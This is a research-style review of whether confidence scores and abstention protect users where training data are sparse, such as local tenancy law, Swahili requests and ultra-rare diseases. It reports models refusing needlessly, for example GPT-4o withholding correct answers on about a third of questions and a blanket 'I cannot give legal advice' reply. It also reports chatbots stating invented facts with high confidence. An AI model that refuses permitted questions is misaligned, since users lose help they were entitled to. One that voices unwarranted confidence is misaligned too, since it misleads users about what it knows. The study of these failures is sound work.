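# Do calibration and abstention protect users where training data are sparse?

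## What would it take for confidence or refusal to protect a user?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions by predicting likely text from patterns in a very large body of training text. Their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, so researchers have looked for ways to warn users. One is confidence, a number that should reflect how likely an answer is to be right. Another is abstention, where the model declines to answer or the surrounding system passes the question to a person. Tests of both usually report averages over broad sets of questions, and well-documented subjects dominate those averages. Much less is certain about sparse-data regions, which are sets of questions on which the model had little training text. The main examples here are local law, minority languages and rare diseases.

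Ross (2026), in *AI & tenancy advice* for the New South Wales Tenants' Union, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about a tenant in the state whose landlord wanted to move back in and had given 41 days' notice by text message. The law requires 60 or 90 days, depending on the tenant's fixed term. Ross judged all three answers broadly right, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave the impression that the period is always 90 days, which could lead a tenant on a short fixed term to fight a valid 60-day notice. Gemini got the period right but said the owner must provide a statutory declaration, a requirement that appeared in none of the sources it linked. Queensland's Residential Tenancies Authority warned in *Be cautious when using AI to understand tenancy law* (2025) that a chatbot may answer a question about the state's law with rules from elsewhere in Australia. In the authority's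 Instagram poll, which was not a representative sample, 42% of respondents said they used AI to interpret that law at least some of the time.

A Swahili speaker has the opposite problem. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, the request "hey siri saa ngapi" and its English original, "hey siri what's the time". The model picked the right intent from 59 options both times, but gave it a probability of 0.98 in English and 0.52 in Swahili. An application that handles only requests above 0.9 would tell the English speaker the time but leave the Swahili speaker waiting for a person.

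*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than ten people in a million. A doctor enters the patient's findings, such as seizures and short stature, and a diagnostic system ranks thousands of diseases. For a patient with an ultra-rare disease, the system might endorse a wrong first candidate, which can lead to needless tests and counselling, sometimes for relatives as well, or it might endorse almost nothing, which leaves the doctor about where they started.

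A system fails to protect a user when it gives a confident wrong answer or withholds a right one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. A reply that gives one deadline for everybody fails. "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" also fails, because the system could usefully explain that deadlines and remedies depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the notice date and the forum. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four responses to a tenancy question: answering, asking for a decisive missing fact, abstaining for lack of a reliable basis for an answer, and referring the tenant to further help. It lists answering when one of the other three was due as a separate serious failure, alongside fabricated citations.

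### The reject option

In pattern recognition, C. K. Chow studied the tradeoff between wrong and withheld answers in 1957, and in 1970 described an optimal rule for a classifier (a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set) that can also decline to give a label. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and $r$ for a refusal. If the most likely label has probability $P$ of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of $1-P$. The classifier should therefore answer when $1-P < r$, that is, when $P > 1-r$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a refusal penalty of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Any probability above 0.8, such as 0.88 or 0.96, leads to the same decision.

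Chow's rule is awkward to apply to the users above for two reasons. The rule uses the true probability $P$, but a model has only an estimate of it. The rule also needs a value for $r$, which depends on where a refused user can go next. A tenant with a free advice service nearby loses little from a refusal, but someone without one loses more, so the rule would set a lower threshold for answering them. With $r = 0.5$, the system should answer whenever $P$ is above 50%.

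*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the input fits several labels, from novelty rejection, where the input falls in a region with little or no training data. The sparse-data problem is mostly one of novelty. A threshold on the highest label probability catches novel inputs only if that probability drops in those regions, and Chow's rule does not ensure that it does.

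The difficulty of pricing a refusal pushed the field towards a different formulation. As *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) recounts, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set explicit costs aside and studied the trade-off between how often a classifier answers and how often its answers are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this to deep neural networks, the family to which language models belong. Their classifier returns a label when its confidence clears a threshold and "don't know" otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

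$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{questions answered wrongly}}{\text{questions answered}}.$$

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is above a threshold. It is called selective classification when the answers are fixed labels. At full coverage, the system answers everything, so selective error equals the ordinary error rate.

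Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a way to choose the threshold. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the algorithm uses labelled examples to run a binary search for a threshold at which a statistical bound on selective error stays within that rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it guaranteed an error of at most 1% with probability 99.9% and still labelled more than 78% of the images. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and future inputs come from the same population, and it covers the error rate over that whole population but not within each small group.

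### Where the numbers come from, and how to grade them

Applying a confidence threshold requires a confidence score. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, collected three kinds from models answering multiple-choice questions. Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words or option letter of its answer, and measuring it requires access to the model's output probabilities. Verbalised confidence is a figure stated in the reply, such as "80% sure", and is the only kind most chatbot users will ever see. Grimbly asked for it in a separate prompt, where the model sometimes chose a different answer, so the verbalised and token-probability scores may refer to different answers. Self-consistency measures agreement across repeated samples. Grimbly drew ten per question, with some randomness; if seven of the ten give the same answer, the confidence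 is 0.7.

Whatever its origin, such a number can be good or bad in separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. No finite test contains enough answers at every exact value of $p$, so the usual measure sorts answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compares the two sides within each bin. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

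$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is the bin's mean confidence. For example, if 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, and the other 40 fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.6 and 55% of them are right, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or eight percentage points. Different bins can give a different ECE for the same answers, so small differences between published ECEs mean little.

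Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its standard measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged, though it may ruin the calibration.

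Each of these properties can fail while another looks excellent. Grimbly's example is a model that gets 30% of its answers right and attaches a confidence of 30% to all of them. Its ECE is near zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Because every answer has the same confidence, a threshold can only make the system answer everything or nothing. If a model with the same accuracy attached 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one, its ECE would be about 0.68, which is very poor, yet an automatic filter with a threshold of 0.985 would let through every right answer and stop every wrong one. A person who read the raw number as "98% sure" would still be badly misled.

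A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold either. For example, a model could answer 1,000 questions and get 300 right, with its 100 most confident answers all wrong, the 300 right answers ranked next, and the other 600 wrong answers last. Each right answer outranks 600 of the 700 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.86, which most papers would report as good discrimination. But at the best threshold, the model answers 400 questions and gets 100 wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. No threshold works for a user who needs 80% of the answers to be right. The AUROC is high anyway because it averages over the whole ranking, while a strict user depends on the answers at the very top.

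### What an average can hide

Each of these measures is calculated over a set of answers, and the choice of set matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.85. It gives 900 to a majority group, and 87% of those are right. It gives the other 100 to a minority group, and 67% of those are right.

| | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
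|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 0.85 | 783 | 87% | −2 points |
| Minority | 100 | 0.85 | 67 | 67% | +18 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.85 | 850 | 85% | 0 |

Calibration is perfect when all users are pooled, with an ECE of zero, but the minority's answers are overconfident by 18 points. A deployer who sets the confidence threshold at 0.8 will accept all of those answers, and 33% of them will be wrong. Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 0.2 would have refused them all if it had been applied to their true accuracy of 0.67.

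The gaps cancel because a bin's overall gap is the size-weighted average of its groups' signed gaps. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the answers and is overconfident by $g$, the rest need to be underconfident by only $wg/(1-w)$ to hide it. This amount shrinks with the group's share, so overconfidence is easier to miss in smaller groups. For a group that makes up a tenth of the answers, it is two points. For one that makes up 1%, it is less than a fifth of a point, well below what a normal test would detect.

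Evaluators should compute every measure separately for each group of users or questions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines group coverage and group selective accuracy this way, counting only the group's members, and focuses particularly on the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. The classifier in that paper does not receive the group as an input, but the evaluator has to know it. The evaluator therefore needs labelled test questions from the small jurisdiction or the small language, and these are often missing.

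### A ceiling that confidence cannot lift

Even flawless confidence has a limit, and the limit depends on accuracy. Let a share $p$ of all the model's answers be right, and require that at least a share $t$ of the answers it releases be right. If the model releases a share $c$ of $N$ answers, at least $tcN$ of those must be right, and there are only $pN$ right answers to draw on. Hence $tcN \le pN$, and

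$$c \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

If a model answers 30% of a group's questions correctly ($p = 0.3$) and 80% of the answers it releases must be correct ($t = 0.8$), coverage cannot exceed 37.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, the best possible filter releases all 300 right answers along with 75 wrong ones, and the other 625 questions go unanswered. A group for which the same model is 75% accurate could reach almost 94% coverage under the same requirement. Differences in accuracy can therefore account for much of the gap in coverage between groups, even with ideal confidence scores.

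Grimbly uses each model's English accuracy as the required accuracy, so the ceiling on coverage is the model's accuracy in the other language divided by its accuracy in English. For seven openly available models answering exam questions in 16 African languages, the ceiling is 50.8%. Jiang and colleagues rearrange the inequality to show that at coverage $c$ the accuracy of the released answers cannot exceed $p/c$ (or 1, if that is smaller), and they recommend checking this limit before comparing confidence scores. Recalibration, which adjusts confidence numbers after training to match observed accuracy, cannot raise the ceiling because it creates no new right answers. A more accurate model or a lower target can. A diagnostic system can also show a short list of candidates, so that $p$ becomes the share of patients whose disease is on the list, but this helps only if the doctor has the means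 to work through it.

### Four tests of protection

Whether confidence or refusal protects people in a sparse-data region comes down to four tests, each applied to the group in question.

To protect users in a group, confidence needs to rank right answers above wrong ones within that group, and a pooled AUROC can be badly misleading about whether it does. Suppose a model answers 1,000 English questions with 80% accuracy, all at a confidence of 0.8, and 1,000 Swahili questions with 40% accuracy, all at 0.4. Its calibration is perfect in both languages and its pooled AUROC is 0.71, but within either language the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence scores show which language is harder for the model but not which Swahili answers to trust. If the model abstained below any threshold between 0.4 and 0.8, it would answer every English question and none of the Swahili ones.

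Selective error also has to be acceptable there, and the acceptable level is lower for a diagnosis than for a request for the time. This is hard to establish for small groups. If a system answers 20 questions about one state's tenancy law and gets them all right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence. High thresholds add to the difficulty because they leave fewer released answers to check.

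A system can pass on error by answering next to nothing, so one has to ask how much of the group it still serves. Coverage gives part of the answer. Yao and colleagues add a quantity that captures the Swahili speaker's complaint directly, the share of all questions where the model was right and the system withheld the answer anyway:

$$\text{right but withheld} = \text{accuracy} - \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective error}).$$

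Multiplying coverage by one minus the selective error gives the share of all questions that the system both answered and got right. Subtracting that share from accuracy gives the share for which the system had a right answer but withheld it. With 60% accuracy, 30% coverage and a selective error of 10%, the system withholds right answers to 33% of all questions, even though 90% of the answers it releases are right.

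Finally, a confidence of 60% protects a tenant only if the tenant reads it as a reason to check, and a refusal helps only if it sends them somewhere better than another chatbot. Benchmarks rarely measure what users do next. Liang and colleagues, for instance, had two legal experts grade a tenancy system's responses, but list as a limitation that the study did not track what users then decided. Ross, who works with tenants, thinks people trust a fluent chatbot because it feels like a confident person. If so, a low confidence score may not easily make users doubt an answer that sounds assured.

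## Does confidence fall as training data thin out?

Ideally, a model would assign low confidence to facts that appeared only a few times in its training data, or decline to state them. Accuracy certainly falls as facts get rarer. Confidence seems to fall too, but by less, and the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot further weakens the link between confidence and accuracy. Models vary greatly in whether they decline to answer when their confidence is low.

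### Rare facts and accuracy

The clearest measurements of accuracy come from open models whose training text researchers can search. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question in a large trivia set. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models at the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To check whether questions about rare things were simply harder, they also retrained a model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy on those questions dropped, which suggests that having fewer relevant documents itself lowers accuracy.

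Developers of the leading models do not publish their training text, so most later work uses a subject's popularity as a stand-in for how much of that text covers it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 simple questions, each labelled with the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject. Larger models did much better than small ones on popular subjects but hardly better on obscure ones. Popularity is a reasonable stand-in for names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between a name's page views and the probability that 22 open models give to the name when they see it without any question. Popularity is a much worse guide to individual facts, because a popular subject such as Queensland also has obscure facts, such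 as its tenancy notice periods.

### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even a model with nothing wrong with it should be expected to make errors about rare facts. Their result applies to base models, which have learned only to continue text, and to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts.

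Suppose the training text consists of 1,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. In 800 of them the birthday also appears in at least one other sentence, and in the other 200 it appears nowhere else. Take one sentence out at random. The chance that the remaining text no longer contains its fact is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new sentences from the same source will give a birthday that the training text lacks. (This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking.)

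A calibrated base model has to match those proportions. If it only repeated birthdays it had seen, it would be giving 100% of its probability to statements that make up 80% of real text. So about 20% of its sentences will give birthdays it has not seen, and there it has to spread its probability over 365 days, of which one is right. Nearly all of those sentences will be false. In outline, the theorem is

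$$\text{error rate} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\text{training statements whose fact appears only once}}{\text{all training statements}} \;-\; \text{miscalibration},$$

with further corrections that are small when the training set is large and plausible falsehoods far outnumber the truths.

A calibrated model that has to guess someone's birthday gives each of the 365 days a probability of about 0.3%, so almost any confidence threshold would stop the guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that their lower bound on errors doesn't apply to a system that can answer "I don't know". Confidence falls less when there are few plausible answers. Someone guessing a notice period would probably choose from three or four round numbers, and a calibrated model doing the same would be about 30% confident and right about 30% of the time. That is still well below any sensible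 threshold for legal information. If chatbots behaved like calibrated base models, thin data would leave users with fewer answers but would not mislead them much.

### What post-training does to the warning

Confidence does not fall as training data thin out, at least in the small open models that researchers can inspect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the chat versions made from them, using 22,267 questions from PopQA and a trivia set. Developers make the chat version by post-training, which is further training on example conversations and on feedback about which replies are better. The researchers measured confidence by token probability, averaged over the words of the answer.

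The base models were at least 95% confident on only 6% to 13% of the questions, and 2.6% to 3.9% of those answers were wrong, which is about what good calibration requires. The chat versions were that confident on 24% to 40% of the questions, and 10% to 26% of those answers were wrong. A deployer who accepted only answers above 0.95 would therefore see an error rate several times higher among the chat model's accepted answers. The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. These errors were most common on subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month, a range that includes a lot of local and specialist material.

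The exact figures may be unreliable because two tables in the paper disagree. In the main table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training, but in a breakdown by question set, it rises on both sets. The tables also give different counts of errors made with near certainty. Both show these errors increasing at least tenfold for every pair of models they share, so the increase looks reliable even if its exact size does not.

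Huang and colleagues also followed one family of models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, through each stage of post-training. The base model made 63 near-certain errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example conversations, to 621 after training on preferences between replies, and to 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Average answer length barely changed, so longer replies do not explain the increase. The chat format accounts for much of the effect. In a separate test on three pairs of models, giving the chat model the question as plain text removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B and most of it for the other two. Even then, all three chat models made at least four times as many near-certain errors as their base models.

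Repeated sampling, the basis of self-consistency, helped little. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that a chat model had got wrong with near certainty, 68% of the errors came back as the same false name. A related score, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for chat models.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model that is confidently wrong still knows the right answer, in which case better training might bring it out. They measured how highly the model ranked the first token (word or piece of a word) of the right answer as it processed the question. That token ranked first in 94% of cases when Mistral-7B was confidently right, but in only 3.8% when it was confidently wrong. The low figure is unsurprising, because the model had by definition preferred another answer. However, the right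 token also ranked below fiftieth in over 35% of the confident errors. They describe this as suppression of the right answer, but the token ranked first about as rarely in the base model (4.1%), and simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states detected no sign of the right answer. The simpler explanation is that the model never learned the fact. Post-training would then have raised the model's confidence in its guess without adding any knowledge.

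### Saying less about obscure subjects

Results for larger commercial models are more encouraging. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as short factual statements, and to return an empty list if they did not know the subject. Precision is the share of a model's statements that Wikipedia and web pages support. Recall is the share of the facts on those pages that the model produced. The study measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used 200 subjects in each popularity band.

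| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |

GPT-5.4 recalled over a third less about the least popular subjects than about the most popular, but its statements were nearly as reliable. A model whose output reflects the limits of its knowledge should behave this way. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open model, also recalled less, but its precision fell by 12 points too, so almost half of its statements about the least popular subjects lacked support.

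GPT-5.4's restraint is partly due to the prompt, which told the models that little-known subjects might yield only five or ten facts. Even the least popular subjects had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata, so the test excluded more obscure subjects, such as a small town's bylaws. Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes" and the "U-Bahn Dresden". GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

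GPT-5.4 also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training had made it tend to avoid talking about individuals. If so, an empty list does not always mean that the model lacks knowledge.

### From low confidence to a refusal

Those results show that models hold back, but not why. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence is the cause. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its token-probability confidence. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to decline. First-round confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o declined far better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to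 answer or decline when its confidence was around 77%.

To show that this was more than a correlation, they intervened inside Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They measured how its internal activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference as it worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Roughly two thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence in the options, and a quarter from changes in how it turned confidence into a decision.

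Confidence drives refusals in these models, so they will refuse few questions where training data are sparse but confidence stays high. The study did not separate popular subjects from obscure ones. It did score how well retrieved text matched each question, and that score predicted refusals very poorly. But the score was also almost unrelated to difficulty, so it is probably weak evidence about sparse data either way.

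GPT-4o also chose poorly which questions to decline. Without the option to decline, it got 63.7% of the questions right. With it, the model declined 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so accuracy among answered questions rose only to 69.1%. It therefore withheld correct answers to about 34% of all questions (63.7 − 30.0), or some 60% of those it declined. Its confidence scores were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for them, and with a ranking that good, a system that answered only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would get at least 81% of them right.

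The prompt may explain some of this, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and told the model it was "better to be safe than sorry". Even so, for deployers who can see token probabilities, a threshold on those may work better than letting the model decide when to decline, though chatbot users cannot set one.

### How often current models guess

Models on the market today differ enormously in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

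$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered wrongly}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}.$$

The denominator includes questions the model declined. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the first three figures below, from late October. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the fourth, from November. Effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it replies.

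| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |

If two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% answers another 295 wrongly, so its selective error, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 37%. The one with a rate of 4% gives 20 wrong answers, and its selective error is just under 4%. Greater knowledge does not ensure that a model guesses less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but the highest rate in the table. Google appears to have worked on the problem, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

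A model can also get a low rate by declining questions it would have got right, because those questions go into the denominator. GPT-4o's rate in the refusal experiment above works out at 19%, which looks respectable, but most of its refusals were unnecessary. Effort settings can also change how often a model abstains. Giordano and Razniewski found that Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort but for only 15 at high effort, while its precision fell from 85% to 77%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such pattern.

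Most importantly for sparse data, each of these rates is an average over many subjects. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson et al., 2025) introduced the test with questions in six domains, including law and health, and models from three different companies each ranked first in at least one. A buyer who needs a model for local law or rare diseases cannot assume that the overall rate applies there.

### Confidence moves less than accuracy

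Some of the shortfall in caution may not be specific to language models. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in 11 models. In their preregistered study, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%.

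Their most useful test keeps the type of question the same and changes only its difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model estimates the age at which they will die and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Between these two margins, the real probability rose by 82 percentage points, while average confidence rose by only 46.

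If confidence is a noisy signal that moves only about half as far as accuracy, it will be too high on hard questions, where accuracy is unusually low. A model with no problem specific to rare facts can therefore still be overconfident about them, because its confidence responds too weakly to difficulty in general.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reacted much more strongly. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, against 0.48 for ordinary chat models, and their ECE on this test was 0.037 against 0.150. Most leading models now reason in this way, but the improvement may not carry over to thin data. Guessing a date of death to within a year is obviously hard, whereas a question about an obscure statute looks just like a question about a famous one, and a model that has never seen the relevant exception has no indication that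 it exists.

### Familiar names, unfamiliar facts

The best-supported explanation is that a model reacts partly to whether it recognises the name, rather than to whether it has learned the particular fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found directions in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model recognises a film, city, song or athlete. Artificially switching on the signal for a known name made the model invent details about unfamiliar things, and switching on the signal for an unknown name made it decline questions about familiar ones.

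In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The model declined to answer by default, and recognising a name suppressed that default. This works well when the model also knows the relevant facts about the names it recognises. But when they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It apparently recognised his name, which was enough to suppress the refusal, but did not know what he had written.

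Training data can be sparse on a whole subject or on one detail of a well-covered subject. A model may detect that a particular disease is missing from its training data. It is less likely to detect a gap when the data cover New South Wales extensively but include almost nothing on one clause of the state's tenancy law, because everything in the question is familiar except the answer.

Abdallah and colleagues tried to measure directly how strongly models favor familiar names, using multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more popular than the right one. As the popularity of the chosen option went from low to high, accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, while average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Most of that drop comes from how they built the questions, however. They scaled popularity within each question so that the most popular option, which was always wrong, scored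 1. A model that picked an option from the top band was therefore almost always wrong. In their detailed figures for one question set, accuracy was highest in the middle band, at 0.565, rather than in the lowest.

The 22 open models were no less accurate overall when the wrong options were famous names, averaging 43.8% compared with 42.5% when the wrong options were drawn at random. Two stronger models did lose some accuracy with famous wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. The open models were about as confident in a famous wrong name as in choices that turned out right half the time, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. When the right answer was "none of the above", the closest a multiple-choice test comes to a refusal, the open models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time.

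An open-ended question can have the same effect. Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 about the Donald L. Conner House, an obscure listed building. The model attributed it to Bruce Goff, a celebrated architect who taught at the University of Oklahoma, and placed it in Norman, where the university is. The reference sources contradicted both claims. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same question with only five facts and did not name an architect.

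## Does withholding the least confident answers help the worst-served group?

Withholding the least confident answers does not reliably help the worst-served group. It usually lowers the error rate over all users, but it can raise that group's error rate. When the group does gain, it often gains less than everyone else. Jones and colleagues found both effects in image and text classifiers and worked out when each occurs. Their account fits rare diseases better than minority languages or local law because of how one defines a group.

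### Five datasets with a misleading cue

Jones and colleagues chose datasets with spurious correlations, in which some attribute of the input usually accompanies one label without being the reason for it. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of waterbirds have water behind them, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background, but it will then tend to fail on a waterbird standing on land. The researchers formed a group from each combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. They trained a classifier on each dataset in the standard way, for average performance, and then made it abstain more and more often.

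| Dataset | Input | Label | Misleading attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | Blond or not | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Pictures of birds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs or not | A medical support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Online comments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic identity | Mixed |
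| MultiNLI | Pairs of sentences | Whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Withholding the least confident answers improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the worst-served group is blond men, each increase in the confidence threshold made the remaining answers about that group less accurate. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, accuracy for the worst-served group did not improve steadily.

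Abstention helped the worst group most on MultiNLI, but even there the group fell further behind. When the classifier answered only half of all questions, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Abstention cut the next-worst group's error rate by more than three quarters, but the worst group's by less than a third.

### Why a higher threshold can backfire

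A confidence threshold removes both right and wrong answers, so its effect on a group depends on which it removes faster as it rises. Jones and colleagues studied this by giving each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Their confidence scale has no upper limit and starts at 0, where a model choosing between two labels assigns them equal probability. Confident answers therefore have large positive margins if right and large negative margins if wrong, while low-confidence answers have margins near 0.

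Let $F(x)$ be the share of a group's answers with a margin of $x$ or less. At a threshold of $\tau$, the model releases the right answers with margins above $\tau$ and the wrong ones with margins below $-\tau$. The group's selective accuracy is therefore

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{1 - F(\tau) + F(-\tau)},$$

and the denominator is the group's coverage. Raising the threshold cuts a widening hole in the middle of the distribution and leaves the two tails.

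Their first proposition covers margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean and left-log-concave. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of $F$ is concave to the left of the mean, so each further equal step into the left tail cuts off at least as large a fraction of the remaining probability. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has both properties. For any such distribution, raising the threshold improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and worsens it for a group that starts below 50%.

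The proof compares the two tails of a group's margin distribution. If the group starts above 50% accuracy, its mean margin is positive, so its released errors lie further from the mean than its released right answers do. The tails thin faster further from the mean, so raising the confidence threshold withholds a larger share of the errors than of the right answers. If the group starts below 50%, the mean is negative and the right answers lie further out, so a larger share of them is withheld.

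Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. The table shows a majority group and two possible minority groups.

| Group | Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage at the threshold | Accuracy at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Minority that starts above 50% | +0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| Minority that starts below 50% | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

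Out of 1,000 questions from the minority with a mean of −0.25, the model gets 401 right and 599 wrong. The threshold withholds 74% of the right answers but only 62% of the wrong ones, leaving 106 right answers and 227 wrong ones. These users get fewer answers, and the answers they do get are less likely to be right. If they make up a tenth of all users, overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 91%, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy will think the threshold works.

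The other minority does gain from withholding the least confident answers, but its gap to the majority widens from 24 to 27 percentage points. Two thirds of its questions now go unanswered, compared with under half of the majority's.

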